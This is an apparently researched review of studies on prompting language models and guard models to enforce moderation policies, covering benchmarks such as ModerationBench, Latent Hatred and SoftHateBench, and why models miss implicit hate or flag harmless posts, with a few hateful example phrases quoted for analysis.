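As with any prompt, a team should check the final wording on posts that it didn't use to write it.

In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on community rules in their original wording. They gave it the description and comment rules of 95 subreddits, which are Reddit communities with their own volunteer moderators. For each subreddit, they collected 500 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 that moderators had left up. GPT-3.5 had to decide whether to remove each comment and, if so, under which rule.

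In the median community, the model was right 64% of the time, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 40%, so it missed most of the comments that moderators had removed. Results varied widely between communities. On r/movies, precision was 95% and recall was 68%. On r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, recall was only 11%. Kumar and colleagues also report an accuracy of 38% for r/askscience, but the published precision and recall would give about 55% on a balanced set. The set probably wasn't balanced, so the low recall is more reliable than the accuracy figure.

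Moderators made some of the errors. Two raters read the 244 comments on which GPT-3.5 and the moderators of r/worldnews disagreed. Of the comments that the model flagged but the moderators left up, the raters agreed with the model on 48%. But GPT-3.5 also missed open insults, including a comment that called another user a moron.

Kumar and colleagues then tested the model on live comments from 62 of the communities, where moderators removed about 2% on average. Precision fell from 83% to 6.2%, mainly because violations were much rarer. The averages imply that in both tests the model flagged roughly 9% of the comments moderators left up, so it hadn't become more prone to false alarms.

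Many of the apparent false alarms may be violations that no moderator had noticed. When other researchers showed Reddit moderators the comments that an earlier tool had flagged, the moderators said they would have removed 95% of them.

When the researchers gave the model the comment being replied to as well, it corrected 35% of a sample of its errors from the live test. They didn't retest comments the model had judged correctly, so they couldn't see how many of those decisions the extra text would have made wrong.

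Changing the model mattered more than changing the prompt. With the same prompts and comments, median recall fell from 63% with the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in March 2023 to 40% with the June version, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. Adding Reddit's sitewide etiquette to the prompt, or telling the model to think step by step, made little difference in the three communities where the researchers tested these changes. A forum that relies on a hosted model could therefore see its enforcement loosen after a model update, even if nobody edits the rules.

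*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gave the approach its usual name and found that a policy's wording could matter more in a prompt than in training a classifier. To train a classifier, annotators turn the policy into thousands of labels, so one annotator's misreading has little effect. A prompted model relies on a single text for the policy's whole meaning.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4o mini sort requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. Moderators had labelled the 2,115 requests in the dataset with categories such as hate and self-harm. The researchers rewrote the policy in several styles without changing its meaning. A version with sections and bullet points did best, and a wordy one did worst. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, were almost equally accurate (78.9% and 79.0%) but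 led the model to classify some requests differently, so the choice of style would have affected which users had a request blocked.

When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy step by step, average accuracy rose, though the effect varied by category. Policy writers should probably add cases and exceptions, and keep their sentences short.

A platform's prompt is only one of the instructions a model receives. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the model developer's instructions take priority over the platform's, and argue that a prompt alone can't guarantee enforcement.

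In October 2025 OpenAI released two open guard models for this task. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models that apply whatever policy the prompt contains, rather than a fixed list of harms. They follow the approach of an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements.

In OpenAI's main test, the prompt contained several policies at once, and a model got credit only if it applied all of them correctly. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from. This scoring rule partly explains the low scores. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right on only 48% of posts. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, the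 larger model's F1 was 0.79, slightly below GPT-5's 0.81.

OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning models, and that these models are hard to run on everything a platform receives. In some areas, such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier that misses little, then sends only the flagged content to the slower reasoning model.

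### ModerationBench

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested policy prompts against a moderation system already in use. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, consists of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky in four sets of 1,000:

- Random posts come from everything on the platform between March and December 2025. The researchers judged 2.7% of them harmful.
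- Moderated posts carry one of nine Bluesky labels. The researchers agreed that 83.7% were harmful.
- Near-moderated posts have no Bluesky label but closely resemble the moderated ones. The researchers judged 34.6% harmful.
- Safe posts come from verified organisations such as newsrooms and charities. None were harmful.

Many posts include pictures, and six of the nine labels cover sexual content, nudity, gore and self-harm. Only the other three, "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", are close to toxicity as annotators usually define it.

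The researchers compared four levels of policy detail. The shortest prompt had only the names of the labels and a definition of each (242 words). A second version added Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), which explain the principles behind the labels. A third instead added detailed rules about what each label does and doesn't cover (1,198 words). The fullest version combined everything, for about 3,000 words, which is still short compared with the some 26,000 words of Meta's policy.

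The table shows the results with the full policy.

| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, moderated posts | F1, near-moderated posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
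| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

Gemini's F1 on random posts was nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, and none of the four models flagged a safe post. Gemma and Qwen, which anyone can download, did better on random posts than GPT-5.6 Terra.

These scores rest on very few harmful posts. At 2.7%, the random set has about 27, though the published recall figures fit a total of 24 better, perhaps because some posts dropped out. If the total is 24, Gemini found 16 harmful posts and raised 13 false alarms, while Bluesky's system found 3 and raised none. That difference is probably too large to be chance. But Gemini's recall of 0.67 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.81, and its lead over Gemma is a difference of about nine false alarms.

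Bluesky's system also works differently. It uses an image classifier from a company called Hive, with fixed cut-offs, to apply the six labels for sexual content, nudity, gore and self-harm. Human moderators apply "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", so a rude post gets no label unless a moderator sees it. The low recall may therefore reflect how few posts moderators look at more than how well they judge them.

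The scores on moderated posts are less impressive than they look, because flagging every post in that set would give an F1 of 0.91. Near-moderated posts are a better test because flagging all of them would give only 0.51, while the models scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Bluesky's score of zero on these posts is uninformative, since the researchers chose them for having no Bluesky label.

### Why detailed rules reduced false alarms

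When the prompt contained only definitions, the models flagged random posts far more often than the researchers did. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

The short definition of "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments that have no constructive purpose. Read literally, it includes swearing about a late train, but the detailed rules allow crude language that expresses exasperation or excitement without attacking anyone. They also exempt dark humour and exaggeration from the rule on threats, so "I'll kill whoever finished the milk" can stay up.

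Exceptions like these matter most when nearly all posts are harmless. If Gemini had flagged 16 more harmless posts, less than 2% of the set, its precision would have dropped from 0.55 to 0.36.

Adding the community guidelines to the detailed rules made the models flag slightly more content again. The guidelines are mostly broad prohibitions, which may make a model more cautious.

Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions it gives its moderators, so Majumdar and colleagues assembled the detailed rules from other documents. They used the language model Claude Sonnet to turn Hive's documentation into policy points, and took wording for the other labels from a Bluesky transparency report. When they labelled the posts, they followed similar exceptions and treated humour, fictional violence and strong language without a target as safe. The detailed prompt therefore gave the models a good deal of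 information about the conventions behind the labels. A written policy is supposed to do that, but a platform whose moderators don't follow its written exceptions would probably gain less from including them in a prompt.

### Which rules the models used

The researchers also asked Gemma and Qwen to quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions on moderated posts. Of the 177 rules, 50% were never quoted by Gemma, 47% were never quoted by Qwen, and about 40% were never quoted by either.

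The models didn't necessarily ignore half the policy, because many of the rules concern fraud, copyright or evading a ban, and posts chosen for labels such as "nudity" and "threat" would seldom break them. The models also picked their quotations after deciding, so a quotation is a justification and may not be the cause of the decision. A platform could still use such counts to find rules worth testing with posts written to break them.

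The two models usually chose the same label, but when they differed, they tended to quote different rules. For example, Gemma labelled an obscene remark about Christ "intolerance", while Qwen labelled it "rude". Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision each time the models differed, but the three-thousand-word policy did not settle these cases for them either. Their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time.

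### Rules or past decisions?

A platform can also put its past decisions in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues kept the short definitions, removed the guidelines and detailed rules, and added ten posts for each of the nine labels, plus ten safe posts. They chose the examples at random, by similarity to the new post, or by picking "prototypical" posts, whose embeddings were closest to the average for their label.

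Prototypical examples worked best for most models, but the Qwen models did worse with examples than with rules. On random posts, Gemini's F1 was 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with the full policy, while GPT-5.6's was 0.42 with examples and 0.41 with the full policy. Those differences are negligible because there were so few harmful posts.

Gemma's F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47. The model found more of the harmful posts (recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92) but raised many more false alarms, probably in part because of how the researchers ran the test. The open models couldn't process a hundred illustrated examples at once, so the researchers had each model judge every post three times, for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and counted the post as harmful if any of the three answers was yes. Each harmless post therefore had three chances to be wrongly flagged.

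Using examples also took Gemma about 6.5 times as long as using the full policy, and cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. With the full policy, Gemma processed about 49 posts with pictures a minute on one high-end graphics processor. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, about 3.7 million a day. Checking them all at that speed would take more than 50 such processors, or over 300 with examples.

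The models did worst when given the examples most similar to the new post, because those examples led them to label too many posts "rude". This is surprising, since similar examples helped in Kim and Lee's study of implicit hate.

The mix of examples may explain it. Suppose the new post is a harmless joke with a swear word. The search finds ten similar posts that Bluesky labelled "rude". The safe examples come from newsrooms, charities and other organisations, so even the closest of them don't show the model a similar joke that Bluesky left alone. Some of the labels were also doubtful, since the researchers considered 16% of the moderated posts harmless. They didn't test whether the mix of examples was the cause, but this would be easy to do by adding similar posts that moderators had approved.

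### Where past decisions did help

Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five most similar past cases regardless of outcome, so the five could include harmless ones. They tested Jev and Laya, two System One Models, which return a choice or a probability instead of prose.

With all 41 of Facebook's hate-speech labels in the prompt, Jev picked the correct outcome for 29.4% of the test sentences. Adding five past cases to the prompt raised this to 51.6%. On the rules of six large Reddit communities, past cases raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1%. They helped Laya less consistently, raising its accuracy from 6.2% to 15.5% on the Facebook rules but lowering it by 1.4 percentage points on the Reddit ones.

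Jev did just as well, scoring 52.5%, when the researchers removed the written rules and replaced the label names in the past cases with arbitrary codes. That test was easier because Jev could pick only from labels that appeared among the five cases. Even so, Jev seems to have relied mainly on the similarity between posts.

Mazzoni and Failla also used the ModerationBench posts, but replaced the pictures with written descriptions. Past cases raised Jev's F1 from 0.73 to 0.79, although similar examples had hurt the models in the original study. These cases had the benchmark's own labels rather than Bluesky's, and could be safe or unsafe. The four sets were merged, so about 30% of the posts were unsafe. Merging them may have made the task easier, since a newsroom's post will tend to retrieve posts from other organisations, all of them safe. Some of the gain could therefore come from recognising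 which set a post belongs to.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe CaseLaw, a system that bases its verdicts entirely on past cases. They work with Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. A trained model first reduces a post to its main claim, its topic and its most suspicious phrases. The system turns this summary into an embedding and finds the 16 closest cases in a library of 40,000 labelled by expert moderators. Each case counts as a vote for its own label only if its similarity to the new post meets that case's own cut-off. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no case qualifies.

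The researchers tested it on posts about antagonism between men and women, which experts had sorted into four levels of risk. They then revised the policy, which changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. The table gives recall in per cent, averaged over the four levels and calculated from the published results.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy prompt without examples | 49.8 | 46.1 |
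| Prompt with retrieved examples from a fixed library | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tuned model with retrieved examples | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 83.9 | 82.8 |

The comparison in the right-hand column unfairly favors CaseLaw. Its library received the new labels, while the fixed library kept the old ones, and the researchers don't appear to have retrained the fine-tuned models. If a fifth of the labels change, any system that still follows the old ones will lose accuracy. A fairer test would retrain the fine-tuned models on the new labels.

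The left-hand column is better evidence, and CaseLaw still leads there by about five points. But CaseLaw needed a great deal of expert work. Lu and colleagues call the system "training-free", which is true only of policy updates. They trained the summarising model on 100,000 annotated posts, and a revision like this one requires relabelling about 8,000 cases.

The policy prompt did much worse in CaseLaw than on ModerationBench, probably because the task was harder to put into words. The task in ModerationBench is mainly to decide whether a post is harmful at all. CaseLaw's experts had to separate low from middling risk in posts that often contain no open insult, a distinction that may be easier to show with examples than to define. A new platform with clear rules and no archive can start with a policy prompt, but a platform with thousands of consistent expert decisions, including decisions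 to leave posts up, will probably get better results by retrieving them.

### Guard models on someone else's policy

Guard models are an obvious choice for moderation, because their developers trained them to recognise harmful content. Majumdar and colleagues compared two of them with the general models they were built on. They tested Llama Guard 4 first with its built-in list of harms, then with Bluesky's policy in place of that list. The developers of the other guard model, Shieldstral, trained it to apply different policies.

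| Model | Policy | Random posts flagged | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | Safe posts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 7.3% |
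| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.6% |

Llama Guard did poorly at first partly because its list of harms differs from Bluesky's. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy reduced its false alarms and raised its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24, but Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on, scored 0.44. On the posts Bluesky had moderated, Llama Guard found 61% of the harmful ones and Scout found 96%.

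Majumdar and colleagues suggest that training on a fixed list makes a model hard to steer with a prompt. The training material may matter too, since developers build such models to check chatbot prompts and replies, not social media posts. Size is another possible cause. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

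Shieldstral had the opposite problem. It found almost all the harmful posts but flagged a third of all posts. The researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm, and counted the post as harmful if any score passed the default cut-off of 0.5. If the errors were independent, ten questions with a false-alarm rate of 4% each would together flag about a third of harmless posts. A higher cut-off, chosen on labelled posts, might have helped considerably, but the researchers didn't try one.

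In OpenAI's test, gpt-oss-safeguard clearly beat the general model it was fine-tuned from, which suggests that fine-tuning can make a model better at following policies. But the test used OpenAI's own policies and labels. ModerationBench didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which can't process images, so how it would handle Bluesky's policy is unknown.

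## Why do prompted models miss hate that contains no hateful words?

A rule against hatred towards a group covers both slurs and polite arguments for expelling that group. A slur is visible in the text, but a reader has to infer what a polite argument implies. Models often fail to make this inference, even when the prompt tells them to look for calls to exclude people.

### What the reader has to supply

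To understand irony, a reader has to know what the writer really thinks. One tweet in ElSherief and colleagues' dataset reads "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". It came from the circle around a hate group, where it mocks Disney for supposedly hiring only foreigners, or only people who aren't white. From someone else, it could be a joke about labour law.

A stereotype leaves the reader to make the generalisation. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in", which implies that a group is criminal without calling anyone a criminal.

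*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-4o often misread metaphorical hate. To understand a metaphor, the reader needs to know what the image stands for. For example, describing the Atlantic as "a big cup of bubble tea" alludes to the enslaved people whom traders threw overboard.

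To understand a coded term, or dog whistle, a reader has to know what insiders mean by it. For instance, three pairs of brackets around "they" indicate that the word refers to Jews.

The most respectable-sounding form of hate without hateful words is an argument that leaves out its conclusion. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) calls this soft hate speech. For example, a writer might claim that groups who increase crime harm the community, and then that a certain group has increased crime in the town. The reader infers that the group is harmful, applies the familiar rule that harmful things should be controlled, and concludes that the group should be expelled, though the writer never said so.

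### Latent Hatred and ToxiGen

ElSherief and colleagues took the tweets in Latent Hatred mainly from the accounts of prominent US hate groups between 2015 and 2017. They removed tweets with listed slurs or swear words and had three people label each remaining one. A BERT model fine-tuned on these labels classified 78.3% of the test tweets correctly and found 66% of the hateful ones. Perspective API classified 63.7% correctly. The published precision and recall imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have classified about as many tweets correctly as Perspective did.

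The researchers also read 100 hateful tweets that their best model had missed. In 25 of them, the hostility depended on how the tweet framed a person or event, as in a headline about "three Muslims convicted". In 19, it came from an implied link between statements, such as "I like him and he's white". Fifteen relied on coded symbols, 15 on irony, and 7 on metaphor.

That model missed 36% of the tweets that incited hatred, for instance by praising Nazis, but only 9% of the ironic ones. The 9% figure is weak evidence that irony is easy to detect. The researchers had found only 134 ironic tweets, so they added others that a classifier had picked out as likely examples, along with posts from other datasets. They acknowledge that tweets a classifier can find are probably easier to classify.

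Implicit hate is hard to find, so Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write it for *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half of the statements are meant to be toxic, and 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs. On a part of the dataset that people had checked, HateBERT, a BERT model that other researchers had adapted to abusive language, could hardly separate toxic statements from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

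After fine-tuning on ToxiGen, HateBERT reached an AUC of 0.96 on that dataset's GPT-3-written statements, but its AUC on the human-written tweets in Latent Hatred rose only from 0.60 to 0.67. Much of what it learned was therefore probably specific to GPT-3's statements.

ToxiGen's labels are also unreliable, because a statement counts as toxic if GPT-3 wrote it in response to toxic examples. In a small check with 62 toxic prompts, people agreed with the label for only 68% of the statements GPT-3 wrote normally and 40% of those it wrote when steered to fool a classifier.

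### How newer models score

*When to Invoke* (2026) still uses both datasets as test sets. Other researchers have trained models on part of ToxiGen, so a high score on it may partly reflect training on its examples.

Su and colleagues tested three recent models on Latent Hatred without giving them examples. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was 81.1% accurate, its open model GPT-OSS 76.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 76.3%. All three scored between 92% and 96% on HateCheck, where most sentences are much more direct.

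Assuming the two test samples were similar, GPT-5 mini did only slightly better than a BERT model from 2021, which had the advantage of training on thousands of tweets from the same dataset. The labels limit how high any model can score, since all three raters agreed on fewer than half of the tweets.

Other results are lower. Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 64.5% for GPT-4 with five examples, on a sample that apparently contained more hate. In Kim and Lee's study, retrieved examples helped a small Qwen model, but its macro-F1 stayed below 0.8.

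Identifying the kind of hate is even harder than detecting it. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a language model scored a macro-F1 of 0.70 when separating hateful tweets from others, but 0.26 when choosing among the six categories in Latent Hatred. Its F1 was 0.60 for white grievance (tweets that present white people as the real victims of racism), 0.24 for irony and 0.08 for incitement. Some of these errors are probably due to the categories. A model could easily recognise that "Hitler was Germany" is hateful without predicting that the dataset labels it as incitement to violence.

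### SoftHateBench

In January 2026, Su and colleagues published a benchmark to test whether models notice hostility in arguments. Its 4,745 items cover 28 target groups, from Muslims and migrants to the working class. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.1 turn openly hateful posts into arguments that leave the hostile conclusion unstated, then write two subtler versions of each.

One subtler version replaces the group's name with a vague or coded phrase. The other reads like an ordinary social media post, often with a disclaimer such as "I'm not against anyone's personal beliefs, but". The table shows the percentage of items that each system flagged as hateful. The last row gives the percentage of items in a 500-item sample for which at least two of three annotators thought a reader could infer the hostility.

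| System | Open hate | Argument naming the group | Group named vaguely | Disguised as a casual post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three BERT-type classifiers, average | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Three guard models, average | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
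| All twelve systems, average | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| Human annotators | – | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

The fall from 76.8% to 21.2% overstates the problem. Su and colleagues kept an open post only if more than seven of eleven detectors flagged it, and at least five of those detectors were among the systems they later tested, so the open posts were unusually easy to detect. They also used the combined scores of two other classifiers to discard arguments that looked hateful, which made the subtle items harder to detect. But GPT-5 mini wasn't one of the filters, and its score still fell from 91.6% to 49.8%.

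Annotators saw the hostility in only 64% of the casual posts, so a model that agreed with them perfectly would flag 64%. That seems a fairer target than 100%. GPT-5 mini is not very far below it, while the average system catches about a third as many posts as the annotators do.

The rewriting can also change what a post says. One openly hateful post threatens to burn a woman's headscarf. In the rewritten version, the writer says that secular states often ban religious clothing and that many institutions have rejected the headscarf. Someone might write that out of contempt for Muslims, but so might a supporter of secular schools.

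Performance also varied by target. GPT-5 mini flagged 85% of the arguments against gay people and only 20% of those against elites. The low rate for elites may not be a failure, since hate-speech rules seldom protect them.

A system that flags everything would get a perfect score on this test, so Su and colleagues also ran three models on a mixture of hateful and harmless items. GPT-5 mini classified 72.6% correctly, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and GPT-OSS 55.1%. These results fit the figures for the casual posts almost exactly if GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless items and the other two almost none. The models were therefore very cautious about flagging, and a prompt that made them slightly less cautious might catch more hateful posts. But the harmless items argued for conclusions such as welcoming or protecting a group, so they were probably easier to recognise as harmless than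 a real, heated argument about immigration would be.

Guard models weren't reliably better than general ones. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 fell from 71.2% on open hate to 0.6% on casual posts. Qwen3Guard flagged 27.7% of the arguments that named the group, but 70.8% when a vague phrase replaced the name, so it may react more to the evasive wording than to the argument.

### Adding the missing steps

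To find out why the models missed these items, Su and colleagues then gave three small models the same texts with some of the hidden reasoning written out. In the crime example, the added premise would be that the group harms our community, and another line would state the rule that harmful things should be controlled.

All three models flagged more items. Qwen3-4B flagged 23.0% of the casual posts at first, 92.4% when given the premise, and 94.2% when given both the premise and the rule. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it.

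That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. "This group harms our community" is itself a hostile statement, and a model might flag it without connecting it to the post. To check, the researchers could attach the same premise to harmless posts. If the model flagged those just as often, the gain would come from the added sentence and not from a better understanding of the original. Even if the explanation is right, a moderator can't use this method directly, because nobody has written down the missing premise on a real platform and the model would have to infer it.

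### Knowing a coded term and recognising its use

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) found that harmful posts could escape toxicity detection when they used dog whistles. They compiled a glossary of more than 300 of these terms and tested whether GPT-3 could identify them and explain their hidden meanings. Its performance varied widely with the type of term and the group targeted. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, notes that GPT-3 did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is.

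A model that can define a term may still fail to recognise it in a post. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), which presents a large dataset of dog whistles in use, gives the example of "soy". Some people use the word to call a man liberal and therefore weak, but it also appears in recipes. A glossary in the prompt helps if the coded sense was missing from the model's training data, but the model must still work out which sense a writer intends. The glossary could even reduce accuracy by leading the model to flag the recipes.

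Newer models still have to trade one kind of error for the other. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested them on Chinese online reviews whose writers disguise complaints, as in the title. The reviews aren't hateful, but the task is similar. With a definition and examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of the coded reviews but flagged too many ordinary ones. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1.

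*SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese slur that a model missed because the writer had replaced it with a similar-sounding word. The paper's system can look up terms in a lexicon with 829 entries. It treats an entry only as background and discards a reading that has no other support, which is a sensible safeguard against the "soy" problem.

They tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro on Chinese posts, asking them to name the target, quote the words that attack it and say whether the post is hate. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 10.6 out of 100 when all three answers had to match the labels exactly, and 31.5 when partly overlapping quotations earned credit. With the lexicon and the rest of the system, which combines the judgements of three simulated readers, the scores rose to 13.3 and 34.4. Exact matching is very strict, and most of these posts probably contain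 no coded term. The lexicon had an entry for only about a tenth of the text segments, so the scores are weak evidence of how much it helped with the terms it did cover.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

In *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) asked two Llama 2 models to explain each post before judging it, which could help if models miss hidden hate because they skip a step. Explaining first improved the models' results on HateCheck and HateXplain, where the hostility is often open, but worsened them on Latent Hatred.

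Training on explanations worked better. Nghiem and Daumé had GPT-3.5 write explanations for posts from eight datasets, guided by the human labels and notes, and fine-tuned several models on about 52,000 of these. On Latent Hatred, both Llama models had F1 scores about 10% higher than the versions that weren't fine-tuned and answered directly. Smaller models didn't benefit, and none of the models did well at naming the six kinds of implicit hate.

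The gain may come from the tens of thousands of correct labels in the training data rather than from reasoning. Fine-tuning the same models on those labeled posts without the explanations would show how much the explanations added.

A model prompted to look for hidden hate can also find it where there is none. Wang and colleagues compared plain GPT-4 with DuPL, a method that has GPT-4 search a comment for possible hateful elements and then argue about each one. On Latent Hatred, DuPL raised accuracy from 64.5% to 66.9% and F1 from 0.66 to 0.74. These figures imply that, for every 100 comments, DuPL caught about 12 more hateful ones but wrongly flagged about 10 more harmless ones.

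The same method did much better on the SBIC dataset, where it caught about 6 more hateful comments per 100 and wrongly flagged only 1 or 2 more. Whether reasoning is worth the extra false alarms therefore depends on the posts.

An explanation can sound convincing whether or not it classifies a post as hate. *SMARTER* shows several model-written explanations of a tweet attacking diversity, taken from Latent Hatred. One calls the tweet coded language that disparages people of colour, while others conclude that it isn't hate.

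Choosing a "reasoning" model also doesn't guarantee that it will reason. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that GPT-5, with its reasoning mode on, sometimes returned no reasoning when the prompt asked for a yes or no. GPT-OSS-20B, which often reasons before answering, flagged far fewer of the casual posts in SoftHateBench than the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The two models differ in many other ways, but general-purpose reasoning clearly wasn't enough to catch these posts.

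### Different treatment for different comments

Wang and colleagues argue that no single procedure suits all implicit hate. Their method, published in August 2026, first sorts comments into three categories by what a reader needs to judge them. A small BERT model does the sorting after training on five examples of each:

- Shallow comments have a meaning that is clear from the words, such as telling black people to go back to the cotton fields. A small BERT model classifies them directly.
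- Targeted comments refer to a person, group or event that the reader has to identify, as in the bubble tea example. GPT-4 explains the references, and a BERT model then reads the comment together with the explanation.
- Context-dependent comments need a missing situation, for instance "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." GPT-4 infers the situation with the help of written rules that the system has revised after working through ten labelled comments.

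The researchers want GPT-4's explanation of a targeted comment not to push the classifier towards either answer, so they don't ask GPT-4 whether the comment is hateful. This may avoid some of the false alarms that come from looking for hate.

They also tried each procedure on every category. The table shows the percentage of Latent Hatred comments that each classified correctly.

| Category | BERT alone | BERT with GPT-4's explanation | GPT-4 with written rules |
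| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | 63.7 | 52.6 | 71.0 |
| Targeted | 60.4 | 81.2 | 72.5 |
| Context-dependent | 60.4 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

Explaining the references greatly improved results on targeted comments but worsened them on shallow ones, where there was little to explain. GPT-4 with rules did better than BERT alone in every category, as expected given its size. The researchers still use BERT for shallow comments because it takes a few hundredths of a second, while GPT-4 takes several seconds or more. Kath and colleagues describe a similar arrangement on large platforms, which send only difficult posts to large models.

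The 81.2% figure needs some caution because the BERT model in that procedure also trains on the test comments, using its own predictions as labels. It has no access to the correct labels for them, but it still adapts to the test set, which GPT-4 can't do. Some of its lead may come from this adaptation and not from the explanations.

Overall, the method classified 69.6% of the Latent Hatred comments correctly, compared with 66.9% for DuPL, though DuPL had the higher F1. Accuracy rose only to 70.1% when people assigned the categories, so better sorting wouldn't help much. The system still treated "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" as a friendly remark, an error Wang and colleagues attribute to the positive words. It also labelled a gamer's foul-mouthed praise for another player as hate.

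### Missing knowledge or reliance on surface words?

Prompted models may miss this kind of hate because they lack the knowledge that a reader brings to the text. Alternatively, they may have that knowledge but classify the text mostly by its surface words. If the first explanation is right, supplying the relevant facts should fix most of the errors.

The results for targeted comments suggest that supplying missing knowledge helps in some cases. A model that has never seen a slur's new spelling can't recognise it through more reasoning. But general background information has helped much less. ElSherief and colleagues added facts about people, groups and concepts from two large databases to their BERT model, and its F1 didn't improve. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, background written by a language model raised macro-F1 from 0.72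 to 0.75 at best. Both methods added the background automatically, so much of it may have been irrelevant to the hostility.

SoftHateBench is stronger evidence against missing knowledge as the main cause. Its simplest arguments name the group and use ordinary words, yet average detection was only 43.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the benchmark's vague and coded phrases, so it must have had the knowledge needed to link them to groups, but as a moderator it flagged only 18.4% of the arguments that used them.

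Reliance on surface words fits these results better, especially those of the BERT-type classifiers. It can't be the whole explanation for larger models, since GPT-5 mini flagged 70% of the arguments that contained no hateful words.

Some misses may instead be disagreements about what counts as hate. A model can identify an argument's hostile conclusion and still classify the argument as a political opinion, much as Kim and Lee's model did with the remark about having less sympathy for refugees. Su and colleagues describe soft hate as "policy-compliant", although their prompt asked the models to flag advocacy of exclusion. Researchers could test this by first asking a model what the writer wants to happen to the group, then asking whether the post breaks the rule. If the model identifies the hostile conclusion and still answers "safe", giving it more knowledge won't help, and the moderator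 should rewrite the rule to specify whether such arguments are allowed.

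## Why do prompted models flag speech that is harmless?

Models that miss hidden hate also flag harmless posts. Many of these false alarms affect people who discuss hatred or belong to the groups it targets, because their posts share many words with abusive ones.

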